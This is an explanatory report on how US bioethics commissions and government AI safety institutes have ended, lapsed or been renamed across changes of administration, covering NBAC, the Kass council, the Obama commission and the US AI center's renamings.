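# Continuity of technology ethics commissions and AI safety institutes across changes of administration

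## What these bodies are and how a government can end them

A bioethics commission is a panel of appointed outsiders that studies moral questions in medicine and biology, mostly in public, and gives advice it cannot enforce. An AI safety institute is a government unit whose technical staff test AI models and develop ways of measuring their risks. Their daily work has little in common, but both depend on the goodwill of officeholders, who can change with each election.

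Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each created a national bioethics commission, and none lasted a year into the next president's term. *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission*, by Wolf, Charo and colleagues, urged the Biden administration to create another after five years without one, but no president has done so. The Commerce Department now has a center for testing AI models, called the US AI center here because its official name has changed twice since 2023. There are few precedents for keeping that center, or a body like it, working through an election, and the bioethics commissions are among the closest.

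### The Tuskegee study and the National Commission

In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began studying the effects of untreated syphilis in men. The study enrolled 600 Black men, 399 with the disease and 201 without, according to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and did not offer them penicillin when it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. On July 25, 1972, the reporter Jean Heller broke the story, using documents that Peter Buxtun, a whistleblower at the Public Health Service, had leaked. The study ended nearly four months later, according to the Associated Press's *50th anniversary* (2022).

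An official panel called the study "ethically unjustified" and asked for it to end. In 1973, the panel also urged Congress to create a permanent body with authority to regulate at least all federally supported research on people, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). Congress instead created a weaker, temporary body, the National Commission, through the *National Research Act*, which became law on July 12, 1974. The commission could investigate how to protect people who take part in medical and behavioral research and recommend what to do.

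The act required the secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to appoint the commission's eleven members within sixty days, choosing them from medicine, law, ethics, theology, the sciences and several other fields. Exactly five had to be people who had done research on human subjects, which left researchers one vote short of a majority. Members served for the life of the commission and chose their own chair. They were to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people, write guidelines based on them, and make recommendations on hard cases such as research on fetuses, children and prisoners. They had 24 months, though the work ran until 1978, and the commission would cease to exist thirty days after its final report.

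Congress also required the secretary to publish each of the commission's recommendations within 60 days, take public comments, and within another 180 days either accept it or publish reasons for refusing. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who directed the staff of the next commission, sees this arrangement as a sign that Congress did not trust HEW to deal with the problem adequately as an internal matter. He argues that Congress took responsibility for the problem by having the commission report to Congress as well as to the executive branch (Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, is also the source for much of what follows on how commissions work).

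The 1974 act also provided for a lasting body, an advisory council inside HEW that would take over once the commission had finished. The council's members would serve staggered four-year terms, and it would be exempt from the automatic expiry that applies to most federal advisory committees. Congress later gave the council's main job, oversight of the research rules, to the President's Commission, a new body that closed in 1983.

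### What a commission does

Commissioners work part-time. They hold hearings, read papers that their staff prepare or commission, argue over drafts and publish reports. Federal law treats the commissions as advisory committees, so they do nearly all of this in public. Capron thinks this openness has improved their work, because people take more care to be accurate and relevant when they speak on the record. He also thinks a commission's only real power is persuasion, and that unanimity strengthens it. Some members of the President's Commission began its study of life-sustaining treatment believing that doctors could never rightly withdraw such care. They changed their minds after starting from a narrower point that everyone accepted, that patients may refuse care that would not give them an outcome they value. The commission that President George W. Bush created (the Kass council, after its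 first chair, Leon Kass) was the exception, because Kass preferred to set out the competing moral positions and did not press for agreement.

Commissions have served different purposes for the politicians who appoint them. Some reports settle a question on which experts already agree. Others work toward a conclusion on a question that still divides people, which Capron considers the greatest service a commission can do. Officials may also refer a subject to a commission because they must appear to take it seriously but would like to be rid of it. Such referrals can still produce good results. In 1980 the country's three major religious organizations pressed the White House about the dangers of human genetic engineering, and President Carter's science adviser passed the matter to the President's Commission. Its report calmed the alarm and proposed continued oversight within the existing agencies.

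A president can even benefit from a report by rejecting part of it. Brian and Cook‐Deegan (2017), in *What's the Use?*, describe how a National Institutes of Health (NIH) panel reported on embryo research in 1994, and President Clinton turned down its most controversial recommendation within hours, placing himself to the panel's right. He adopted many of its other recommendations.

A commission cannot follow up on its recommendations once it has closed. The President's Commission advised the government on compensating people injured in research, and Capron notes that the federal research offices had still not acted after four decades. For that commission, Congress extended the duty to reply to recommendations to other agencies. This was of limited help because only Congress could enforce the duty, and a closed commission could not object if an agency failed to reply.

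### What an AI safety institute does

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three as technical government institutions with no regulatory powers and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. Their work centers on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves across a set of tasks. Examiners might check whether a model helps with a cyberattack, supplies expert-level knowledge of dangerous chemistry, acts for long stretches without human control, or drops its safeguards when a user tries to trick it.

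This takes staff, money and access. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government renamed in 2025, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before their developers release them. The US AI center started far smaller, with $10 million and about a dozen people in 2024. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's current tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with AI developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. The center also helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. Institutes therefore give advice, as commissions do, but they base it on their own measurements, while commissions rely on testimony and argument.

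When a commission closes, it leaves finished reports behind, and a report on informed consent is still largely relevant ten years later. An institute's results go out of date quickly. The US AI center assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, and NIST already lists a publication on that model too. Closing an institute would stop the supply of results, disperse the people who produced them, and break up their working relationships.

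Access is also fragile because companies may cooperate with institutes partly to avoid stronger government enforcement, as Araujo and colleagues suggest. If that is right, an institute can lose some of its leverage while keeping all its staff when a new administration makes plain that it has no interest in regulating.

### The legal terms

An executive order is a written directive from a president, often used to create advisory committees, and a later president can generally revoke it (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). A statute is a law passed by the legislature, and only another act can repeal it. A charter sets out a federal advisory committee's mission and duties. The committee must file its charter before it can meet and renew it every two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). A sunset is a date on which a body or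 law expires unless the legislature renews it. An authorization is a law that creates or continues a program and permits Congress to fund it, and an appropriation is the law that provides the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012) describes the two as successive steps.

Congress can keep a program running by appropriating money after the program's authorization has expired, unless the underlying law forbids it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* page. Even if a statute gives an advisory committee an indefinite life, the committee cannot conduct business without an approved charter.

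### How a body ends or changes

A government can end or change one of these bodies in seven ways: revoking its mandate, letting it expire, dismissing its members, cutting its funding, leaving vacancies open, renaming it, or giving it new orders under the old name.

The most obvious way to end a body is to revoke its legal basis. A president can rescind the order that created it, or Congress can repeal its statute, which is much harder because both houses have to agree. A body can also expire when its charter runs out or its sunset date arrives. Expiry is easy to overlook because it needs no decision, so an incoming administration can let a body lapse by doing nothing. The National Commission expired by design after finishing its work.

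The next three ways leave the body legally in existence for a time but remove what it needs to function. A president can dismiss the members before the charter expires, as President Obama's White House did with the Kass council in 2009. A government can also cut a body's funding without changing its mandate. In early 2025, the US AI center narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the new administration's cost-cutting team, as Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

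A single unfilled seat can be enough to end a commission. In the late 1980s Congress created a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee under a board of six senators and six representatives. The board was split evenly between the parties, presumably to guard against partisanship, which gave either side a veto. When a seat on the committee fell vacant, the board could not agree on how to fill it, and work stopped. The committee never published a report, and Wolf and colleagues call it a failed effort.

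Renaming a body may change a lot or very little. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. Its 2026 name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government as a whole has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST says that Lutnick "re-established" the institute in 2025, yet it lists publications from all three periods in a single sequence.

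A change is hardest to see from outside when a government gives a body new orders but keeps its name. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the British institute's mandate shifted twice in its first 15 months, first from broad AI safety toward national security while it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and then formally in February 2025, when it was renamed. Ministers needed no vote in Parliament for either change because the institute has no basis in legislation.

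### The federal bioethics bodies, 1974 to 2016

Capron lists seven federal bioethics bodies. The table uses his dates and his list of their publications, which includes white papers and collections of readings as well as formal reports. NBAC is the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, and the Obama commission is the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues.

| Body | Dates | Created by | Members appointed by | Publications | Change of president it met |
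|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | 1974–1978 | Congress | Secretary of HEW | 10 | Nixon to Ford (1974), weeks after the act; Ford to Carter (1977) |
| President's Commission | 1980–1983 | Congress | Carter (first eleven); Reagan (eight vacancies) | 12 | Carter to Reagan (1981) |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | 1988–1990 | Congress | Congress | None | Reagan to George H. W. Bush (1989) |
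| Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments | 1994–1995 | Clinton | Clinton | 1 | None |
| NBAC | 1996–2001 | Clinton | Clinton | 6 | Clinton to George W. Bush (2001) |
| Kass council | 2001–2009 | George W. Bush | George W. Bush | 10 | George W. Bush to Obama (2009) |
| Obama commission | 2010–2016 | Obama | Obama | 10 | None; it last met in August 2016 |

Some dates depend on what counts as a body's beginning or end. A staff history by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues dates the President's Commission from 1978, the year Congress authorized it. Wolf and colleagues date the Obama commission from 2009, when Obama signed the order creating it, to 2017.

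Congress created the National Commission and the President's Commission, and each worked for more than a year under a president who took office after it began. No body created by a president did so. This suggests that bodies created by statute are more likely to survive a change of administration, but the pattern rests on very few cases, and the third body Congress created collapsed over a vacancy. Neither of the two that survived lasted long enough to show how a permanent commission would have fared.

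Brian and Cook‐Deegan instead count nine bodies, adding HEW's Ethics Advisory Board, which they date from 1974 to 1979, and the NIH embryo panel whose advice Clinton used as a foil. Wolf and colleagues name only five major commissions, leaving out the radiation committee as too specialized and the congressional committee as a failure.

Whether a body survives a change of president is a separate question from whether its findings do. The National Commission closed in 1978, but its Belmont Report, a short statement of ethical principles, still underlies the federal rules for research on people.

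## What happened to the US bioethics commissions after the elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016

The executive orders that created NBAC, the Kass council and the Obama commission each set the body to end after two years unless the president extended it. The last extensions expired in the autumn after a new president took office, on October 3, 2001 for NBAC, September 30, 2009 for the Kass council and September 30, 2017 for the Obama commission. If a new president did nothing, his predecessor's commission would end within nine months. George W. Bush let NBAC expire and then created the Kass council. Obama dismissed the Kass council's members before its expiry date. The Obama commission had stopped work by the time Trump took office, and he let it expire without replacing it.

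### 2001: NBAC expires and Bush starts again

President Clinton signed the order creating the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) on October 3, 1995, the day he received the final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. Under the order (White House, 1995), NBAC was to advise the National Science and Technology Council, through which a president coordinates science policy across agencies. It was to begin with the protection of research participants and the use of genetic information, and it needed the Council's approval to add subjects of its own. The Department of Health and Human Services paid for it.

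Clinton took almost ten months to fill the seats. BioCentury's *The national bioethics committee; Light's out for reform* (1996) reported in July 1996 that the White House had named the members, and that the delay had kept the commission from starting work. In September, Clinton's *Executive Order 13018* (1996) raised the maximum number of members from 15 to 18. Clinton also extended the commission twice. The White House's *Further Amendment to Executive Order 12975* (1997) moved the end date to October 3, 1999, and an order in the Federal Register (1999) moved it to October 3, 2001, more than eight months after his presidency ended.

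Bush inherited a working commission, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC), chaired by Harold Shapiro, the president of Princeton University. It published two reports in 2001, one on clinical trials in developing countries and one on research with human participants generally. On August 9, when NBAC had eight weeks left to run, Bush gave a televised address on embryonic stem cells. He said he would allow federal funding for research on existing cell lines but restrict it for new ones, and he proposed a council to examine the ethics, according to *The US President's Council on Bioethics (2001-2009)*, a history from Arizona State University's Embryo Project.

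Bush had a plain reason to want new advisers. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) had found in 1999 that the hope of treatments justified destroying embryos to obtain stem cells, as Richard Doerflinger recounts in the Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Federal Bioethics Commissions and Bias Against the Unborn*. The institute opposes abortion, and Doerflinger testified before several of these bodies for the US Catholic bishops. Bush let NBAC expire on October 3, 2001, and signed Executive Order 13237 on November 28. The order does not mention NBAC.

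*Creation of the President's Council on Bioethics* (2001), Bush's order in the Federal Register, kept NBAC's limit of 18 members and left the costs with HHS. It called the new body a council instead of a commission and had it advise the president directly. Clinton had asked NBAC for advice on government programs and for principles to govern research, whereas Bush asked the council for "fundamental inquiry into the human and moral significance" of new biology. The order told members to put explaining competing moral positions ahead of reaching consensus, and it barred federal employees from membership.

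Bush chose Leon Kass as chair, a professor at the University of Chicago who had argued against cloning in a 1997 essay, "The Wisdom of Repugnance". Kass proposed the other seventeen members, and Bush approved them all. Kass opened the first meeting, in January 2002, with a reading of Hawthorne's story "The Birthmark", in which a scientist kills his wife by removing the only blemish on her face. Admirers praised this turn to the humanities, while critics complained that stem cell policy would now rest on literature.

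The council's first report, on cloning, came out that July. The members unanimously recommended a ban on cloning to produce children. They were free to disagree, and they divided over cloning embryos for research, but the report still proposed a four-year moratorium on it. The moratorium satisfied neither the scientists who wanted to do the research nor the anti-abortion groups that wanted it banned. Kass thought journalists had covered the politics of the report and ignored its reasoning, and the council made few recommendations in its later reports.

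### 2009: the Kass council gets a day's notice

Kass stepped down as chair in 2005 but stayed on as a member. Edmund Pellegrino, a professor of medicine and philosophy at Georgetown University, replaced him as chair. Bush renewed the council in 2003, 2005 and 2007, according to editors' notes in the Federal Register (2001). The last renewal extended it to September 30, 2009. After Obama won the 2008 election, the council was advised to assume it could keep working until then.

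On June 10, 2009, the White House sent letters to all 18 members of the President's Council on Bioethics, ending their appointments at the close of business the next day. *President's Council on Bioethics* (Pellegrino and Davis, 2009), written by the council's chair and a member of his staff, gives the fullest account. The council had planned to approve its last two publications at a final meeting on June 25 and 26. These were a comprehensive report on the ethics of organ transplantation and a white paper, *Health Care and the Common Good*, which the members meant to release at once because Congress and the country were debating health care reform. The White House had the meeting cancelled, and both documents remained unfinished.

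The council's term had nearly sixteen weeks left. The Embryo Project history gives two weeks, which appears to be the time left until the cancelled meeting, not until the end of the term.

That June, Obama dismissed the council's members but did not revoke Bush's order. Under the order, members whose terms had expired could serve until the president named successors. This clause protects a body when a president is slow to fill seats, but it does not stop a president from deliberately emptying them.

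The White House gave two explanations for dismissing the council. Don Gips, who handled presidential appointments, wrote in the dismissal letter that the president valued "objective and non-ideological bioethics advice" and was rethinking what a commission should be for. Reid Cherlin, a press officer, told *The New York Times* that the Bush administration had designed the council as "a philosophically leaning advisory group" that favored discussion over consensus, and that its replacement would offer "practical policy options". The Center for Genetics and Society reproduced part of the *Times* report, in which several bioethicists said it was not entirely fair to call the council more ideological than its predecessors.

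Gips hinted in his letter at a complaint about the members' politics, while Cherlin's statement was about their method. Either would be a reason to let the council expire in September, but neither explains why it was dissolved in June. Pellegrino and Davis report that some observers thought the White House was retaliating because several members had signed a public statement disagreeing with Obama's stem cell policy, while others thought it wanted to stop the council's last two publications. The date, two weeks before the meeting, fits the second theory. The white paper's content does not fit it well, because the paper tried to base the case for cost control and universal coverage, both of which Obama wanted, on the common good. Pellegrino and Davis adopt neither theory and write that members served at the pleasure of the president, who owed them no explanation.

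Reaction outside the council was milder than the manner of its dismissal might suggest. Evan Rosa, writing for the Center for Bioethics and Culture (2009), which had given awards to two council members, had expected Obama not to renew the council. He was troubled by its early end and the reason given for it, since he could not see how a commission could offer practical options on moral questions without relying on some philosophy. First Things' *Lament for a Bioethics Council*, published in the religious magazine's own name, conceded that the council had been biased and noted that five of its 27 past and present members had close ties to the magazine. It called the dismissal "neither surprising nor unprecedented" and mainly regretted the loss of reports such as *Beyond Therapy*, a long inquiry into the use of biotechnology for human enhancement. Many bioethicists were less sorry. Ronald Green's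 article *The President's Council on Bioethics* (2010) describes the council as controversial from beginning to end and notes that some will regard it as a failed experiment.

Obama created the successor to Bush's bioethics council on November 24, 2009, in the White House's *Executive Order 13521* (2009), which superseded Bush's order. He restored the word "commission" to the name and cut the maximum size from 18 to 13. The commission would still advise the president, but Obama also asked it to recommend "any legal, regulatory, or policy actions" it thought appropriate. The order dropped Bush's instruction to prefer competing positions to consensus. It placed the commission inside HHS, whereas Bush's council had only received money and staff from the department. Obama also lifted the ban on federal employees as members and reserved one to three seats for scientists or bioethicists from the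 executive branch.

Amy Gutmann, the president of the University of Pennsylvania, became chair, with James Wagner as vice chair. Obama promised "practical and policy-related analyses" in the White House's *President Obama Establishes New Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues*, much as Cherlin had in June. The commission did not start work until the spring of 2010, when it had all thirteen members, leaving the country without a sitting bioethics commission for most of a year. First Things' *Nothing to See Here* took the slow start as evidence that the administration wanted to avoid debating bioethics at all. However, Clinton had been just as slow with NBAC, and no one has suggested that he had that motive.

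### 2016 and 2017: the Obama commission closes and nothing follows

The two-year term of Obama's bioethics commission was due to end on November 24, 2011. He extended it to September 2013 the day before, in the Federal Register's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2011). The last extension came in 2015, when the Federal Register's *Continuance or Reestablishment of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2015) renewed 40 committees, including the bioethics commission, until September 30, 2017. This authorized the commission to continue for the first eight months of the next president's term.

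President Obama's bioethics commission held its last meeting at the end of August 2016, more than two months before the election and thirteen months before its authority ran out. It had spent part of its final year on the history and future of bodies like itself, and had asked speakers how such commissions had affected health policy. One speaker, the health policy scholar Jason Schwartz, later published his answer in *A Broader Bioethics* (2017). The commission's office took longer to close. The New York City Bar Association (2021) dates its end to January 2017, but *Dear Mr. President*, an early appeal in Bioethics Today for Trump to appoint his own commission, describes staff still winding down the office and archiving its papers after that.

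Trump could have answered that appeal without a new order, because Obama's was still in force and allowed him to name thirteen new members and a chair. On September 29, 2017, the day before that authority lapsed, he signed his own renewal order, now on the archived White House site. It continued 32 advisory committees, including two in HHS that dealt with HIV and with antibiotic-resistant bacteria, but not the bioethics commission. It is hard to say whether anyone in the White House weighed the omission. The commission had no members left to speak up for it and had not met for a year.

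When Obama ended the previous commission in 2009, he did so through a visible decision that he had to explain and was criticized for. Trump did not have to explain anything. Seth Higgins, a conservative writer, later observed that few people had noticed the commission's disappearance.

### The years without a commission

The nearest thing to a bioethics commission in Trump's first term was the Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board. In August 2020 it reviewed 14 proposals submitted to the NIH for research involving human fetal tissue, and recommended against funding most of them. Doerflinger reports that the members unanimously rejected two for failings such as not showing why fetal tissue was necessary or not paying enough attention to the parents' informed consent. They approved one by nine votes to six because it would test whether another source of tissue could be used instead.

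The 2020 board reviewed individual grant applications, which the earlier commissions could not do. Clinton, Bush and Obama each wanted general advice, and their orders barred the commissions from reviewing or approving specific projects. The board had no mandate to hold a public discussion of bioethics or choose its own subjects, so it replaced the commission only in the loose sense that it was the one new federal ethics panel of those years.

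Lawrence Goldstein, a scientist at the University of California in San Diego and the board's strongest supporter of fetal tissue research, complained of "obvious bias in the membership". Most members did oppose abortion, as Doerflinger accepts, but he replies that earlier panels leaned at least as far the other way. He counts at least five of the seven federal bodies that had advised on embryo or fetal research as overwhelmingly biased against the unborn. Doerflinger is a partisan in this dispute, which is a reason for caution about his verdicts on the panels, but his practical point does not depend on them. He argues that a panel's advice is of no use to an administration that rejects the moral premises it starts from. Obama's White House had said something similar about the Kass council.

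President Biden created no commission either, despite requests that began before he took office. A committee of the New York City Bar Association wrote to his transition team asking him to reinstate Obama's commission, citing the pandemic as proof of the need. On February 28, 2022, Marcia McNutt and Victor Dzau, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Medicine, made a more prominent appeal in a letter to Alondra Nelson, then acting head of the White House science office (National Academies, 2022). The idea had some support inside the White House, since their letter traces it to a recent discussion with Kei Koizumi, Nelson's deputy for policy, who had briefed an Academies council.

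The white paper by Wolf and colleagues accompanied the letter. Its working group included former members of each of the last three commissions, among them Charo and Capron from NBAC, Rebecca Dresser from the Kass council and Christine Grady from Obama's commission. The group treated the executive orders that founded those commissions as a template, so Biden could have acted without Congress. It mostly wanted to change the subjects a commission would cover. It listed the ethics of pandemic research and of rationing treatments, the health effects of climate change, and medical algorithms that might be racially biased, and it asked for members who knew these fields. *NAS and NAM Presidents, Other Experts Urge Biden Administration* (Galvin, 2022) announced the appeal to the press on March 2, but no executive order followed.

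Conservatives were asking for a commission too. Higgins called for one in a Public Discourse essay, which Mosaic excerpted in *Bring Back the President's Council on Bioethics* (2023). A National Catholic Bioethics Center piece with the same title makes the same demand. Their model is Bush's council. Higgins wants the next president to state a moral vision first, as Bush did in August 2001, and then appoint a council to work on transgender medicine, gene editing and other questions. He argues against a new agency, which he thinks would be costly and a target for capture by the biomedical industry.

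People on both sides missed the commission, but they probably wanted different things from it. The Academies' group wanted a panel to build consensus on public health and climate, while Higgins wanted one that would start from the president's own moral commitments. Granting either request would probably have disappointed the people who made the other, which may partly explain why two presidents in a row found it easy to grant neither.

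Higgins also writes that the disappearance broke a fifty-year tradition, which overstates how regular the tradition was. If one counts only the five major commissions that Wolf and colleagues recognize, none was at work for thirteen years, from 1983 to 1996. The present gap, counted from the Obama commission's last meeting, has lasted about ten years.

Trump has not created a bioethics commission in his second term, though he has created commissions on other subjects. In February 2025 he set up the Make America Healthy Again Commission to find the causes of a long rise in chronic illness, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the Make America Healthy Again Commission* (2025). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. leads it, and *Trump Issues Executive Order to Create Health Commission* (2025), from the behavioral and brain science federation FABBS, reports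 that its other members are top officials from fourteen departments and several agencies. In May he created a Religious Liberty Commission under Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, as Axios' *Trump signs order creating commission on religious liberty* (2025) reported. This commission is the same legal type of advisory committee as the old bioethics bodies.

In September 2025, President Trump renewed 22 advisory committees until September 30, 2027 (*Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees*, Federal Register, 2025). Seven advise on national monuments and none on bioethics. The list had shrunk from 40 committees in 2015 to 32 in 2017, so the bioethics commission is one of many bodies that have dropped off it.

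The closest thing to a new commission in 2026 is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a science panel that also existed under earlier presidents. Trump appointed his first members in March, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). Questions that used to go to bioethics commissions still arise. NBAC and the Kass council each held hearings and wrote a report on stem cells. In 2026 the NIH instead requested public comments on how to reduce reliance on human embryonic stem cells in the research it supports, and the Charlotte Lozier Institute submitted its comments that April.

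### How different the three bodies were

| | NBAC | Kass council | Obama commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding order | 12975, October 3, 1995 | 13237, November 28, 2001 | 13521, November 24, 2009 |
| Chair | Harold Shapiro | Leon Kass, then Edmund Pellegrino | Amy Gutmann |
| Maximum size | 15, later 18 | 18 | 13 |
| Adviser to | National Science and Technology Council and other agencies | President | President |
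| Mandate | Principles for research on people; genetic information | Moral meaning of new biology; a forum for national discussion | Policies for ethical research, health care and technology |
| Method | Consensus | Open disagreement | Consensus |
| Federal employees as members | None | Barred | One to three |
| Host department | HHS (funds and support) | HHS (funds and support) | HHS (inside the department) |
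| Life without extension | Two years | Two years | Two years |
| Ending | Expired, October 2001 | White House dismissed the members, June 2009 | Last met August 2016; authority lapsed September 2017 |

Schwartz thinks the basic design of these commissions changed little in forty years. In his view, most accounts give too much attention to their differences, above all in method, where the Kass council stands out, and these differences, though real, can hide the continuity. Presidents or their appointees picked the members, who came from a mix of the sciences, law, medicine and the humanities, and people who thought of themselves as bioethicists were always a minority. Every commission worked in public. Officials funded the commissions and suggested topics but left the members to reach their own conclusions. Schwartz thinks the drawback of this independence was that governments ignored or rejected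 recommendations rather often.

He finds the same continuity in the commissions' topics. They wrote overwhelmingly about research on human subjects and about new biotechnologies, especially those that touch the beginning or end of life. Each of the last three took up a new biotechnology early on at the government's request: cloning for NBAC, stem cells for the Kass council and synthetic biology for Obama's commission. Reports on other matters, such as the Kass council's report on care for the elderly, were rare.

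The executive orders support his account, in places more strongly than he claims. All three presidents told their commissions to rank subjects by much the same criteria, including urgency or importance and whether another body could handle the matter. Bush asked his council to consider a subject's connection to "the goal of Federal advancement of science and technology". Eight years later, Obama's drafters, evidently working from Bush's text, kept those words in the order that replaced the council, even though a press officer had said the new body would be quite different.

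Even the commissions' methods differed less in practice than on paper. The Kass council agreed unanimously on banning cloning to produce children and, according to Doerflinger, on the need to regulate reproductive technologies.

Schwartz's list of similarities leaves out the members' moral views, which did change. A lawyer, a physician, a theologian and a philosopher can all think alike about embryos, so a similar mix of professions is little evidence of similar views. Doerflinger says that no member of NBAC held a pro-life view of early human life. Of the Kass council's 17 active members, he counts six who believed the embryo has a person's right to life, seven who did not, and four in between. These are his own classifications, but according to the Embryo Project history, the council's defenders also pointed out that at least half its members had publicly supported creating stem cell lines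 from embryos. The choice of members therefore mattered a good deal on the question that most interested presidents.

Neither method nor membership seems to have decided whether a commission lasted. NBAC sought agreement, and Bush let it expire. The Kass council published its disagreements, and Obama dismissed it. Obama's own commission returned to seeking agreement and making practical recommendations, but Trump did not renew it. All three operated under orders that any president could let lapse and that were due to expire in the next president's first year. Three cases cannot prove that these terms caused the commissions to end, and a president who admired his predecessor's commission might have kept it, though none of the three incoming presidents did.

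Schwartz advised the Trump administration to have a bioethics commission study new subjects. Past commissions had written almost nothing on access to health care, its cost, mental health or population health. He thought a commission could take these up and align its work more closely with an administration's priorities, provided that it guarded its independence. The 2025 health commission took up one such subject, the spread of chronic illness, but its members run the departments whose policies an outside commission would have been free to criticize.

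## Deciding what should survive an election

Anyone trying to carry one of these bodies through an election has to decide whether the body itself, its function or its findings must survive. The body is the organization, with its members, staff and mandate. Its function is the job it does, such as reviewing research proposals or testing AI models, which another organization can sometimes take over. Its findings are the reports, principles and measurements it has produced, which people can keep using after it closes. Preserving the body is usually hardest, so it makes sense to ask first whether preserving its function or findings would be enough.

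### The case for a new body under each president

A president is more likely to act on advice from people he chose. The fullest review of the early commissions, *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993) by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, observed that legislators and professionals weigh advice from groups they have created differently from other advice. In an example it gave, the source of the advice seems to have mattered more than the content. In 1973 officials at HEW proposed rules for research on human fetuses, and their revised version caused an uproar the next year. Congress gave the subject to the National Commission, which made similar recommendations and won praise from all sides.

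Presidents sometimes use advice from people they did not choose. In 1988 the Reagan administration convened a panel on transplanting fetal tissue into patients, and it voted 17 to 4 that federal funding was acceptable with safeguards. President George H. W. Bush's health secretary disregarded the vote and extended a ban on the funding in 1989. In January 1993 President Clinton, who agreed with the panel, lifted the ban and told the NIH to write guidelines based on its report.

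There is also a democratic argument for letting a commission end with the administration that appointed it. A new president has won the right to set the government's priorities, including which questions it seeks advice on. If he had to keep his predecessor's commission, its members could spend his first two years on subjects he did not intend to act on. But hardly anyone votes for a president because of a bioethics commission, and a body that only gives advice cannot overrule the voters. Many of these subjects also need legislation from Congress, which voters elect too.

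A new mandate can also correct a slanted one. Doerflinger complained that most federal panels were biased against the unborn, and others complained of bias on the Kass council. *Leon Kass and the Demise of the Council on Bioethics* (2009), a blog post, accuses Kass of pressing the White House in 2004 to dismiss Elizabeth Blackburn, a scientist on the council who disagreed with him. The post says he then filled three vacancies with people who broadly shared his views, though Kass wrote that he had known nothing about their views. The writer is plainly hostile to Kass but admired the council's discussions and had mixed feelings about its end. If either complaint is fair, a law protecting the body concerned would also have protected its bias.

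Different questions may also need different kinds of commission. Kaebnick (2017), in *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives*, suggests that research on human subjects calls for recommendations that officials can act on, while human enhancement might call for a deep inquiry that does not aim at consensus. He also recalls that Harold Shapiro, NBAC's chair, told members of the bodies he led not to take themselves too seriously, because other bodies would add to, correct and perhaps replace their work.

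This assumes that the new president will create a body of his own, and presidents often have not. Thirteen years passed between the closing of the President's Commission and the start of NBAC. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) notes that there was little public work on bioethics in the 1980s, when Americans were deeply divided over several moral questions. Two presidents since 2017 have not created a commission either, and going a decade without one does not correct the bias of a slanted predecessor.

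### Capron's case for a standing commission

Capron wanted another national commission, but he did not think Obama's should have continued unchanged under Trump. He proposed that Congress create a permanent commission, with members appointed by the president to limited, staggered terms. The law would assign it specific tasks, and the president or the commission could add others. Members would come from outside government, and the affected agencies would send liaison officers to supply information. He pointed to the French national committee, which has worked under successive presidents since 1983.

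One of Capron's reasons is that a lasting commission can build on its past work. The Office of Technology Assessment found some support for this. The National Commission's report on research with prisoners was much more polished than its earlier report on fetuses, and Capron, who was executive director of the President's Commission, thought that commission's later reports were better too. His view is not independent evidence, but the agency's explanation is plausible. Any group needs time to learn how to work together, and a new one has to start again. A commission that has handled one subject well also earns respect that helps it with the next, and that respect is lost when the commission closes.

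Capron also argues that medicine will keep producing dilemmas, and that officials could refer each one to a commission that already exists. Because Congress would create the commission and the president would appoint its members, both branches would have a stake in its work. Capron adds that a link to Congress would help the commission get answers from reluctant agencies.

The most serious objection is that a standing commission might be a bad one. The Office of Technology Assessment listed capture by political interests among the dangers of a central body. It found little support for a permanent commission on bioethics in general, because people feared it would perpetuate itself and search for a mission. One former member of the National Commission said that after only four years the members' ideas had become less fresh and their responses reflexive. Giving more politicians a stake in a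 commission also lets more of them obstruct it. New Jersey's legislature set up a permanent bioethics commission in 1985 with four legislators among its members, and three of them spent much of their time trying to disband it.

Capron's partial answer is staggered terms, under which Reagan filled eight vacancies on the President's Commission and a total of 21 people served. New members interrupted reports that were under way, but Capron thinks this was worth it because they linked the commission to the current administration. Their reactions also tested whether a draft could persuade people who had not helped write it.

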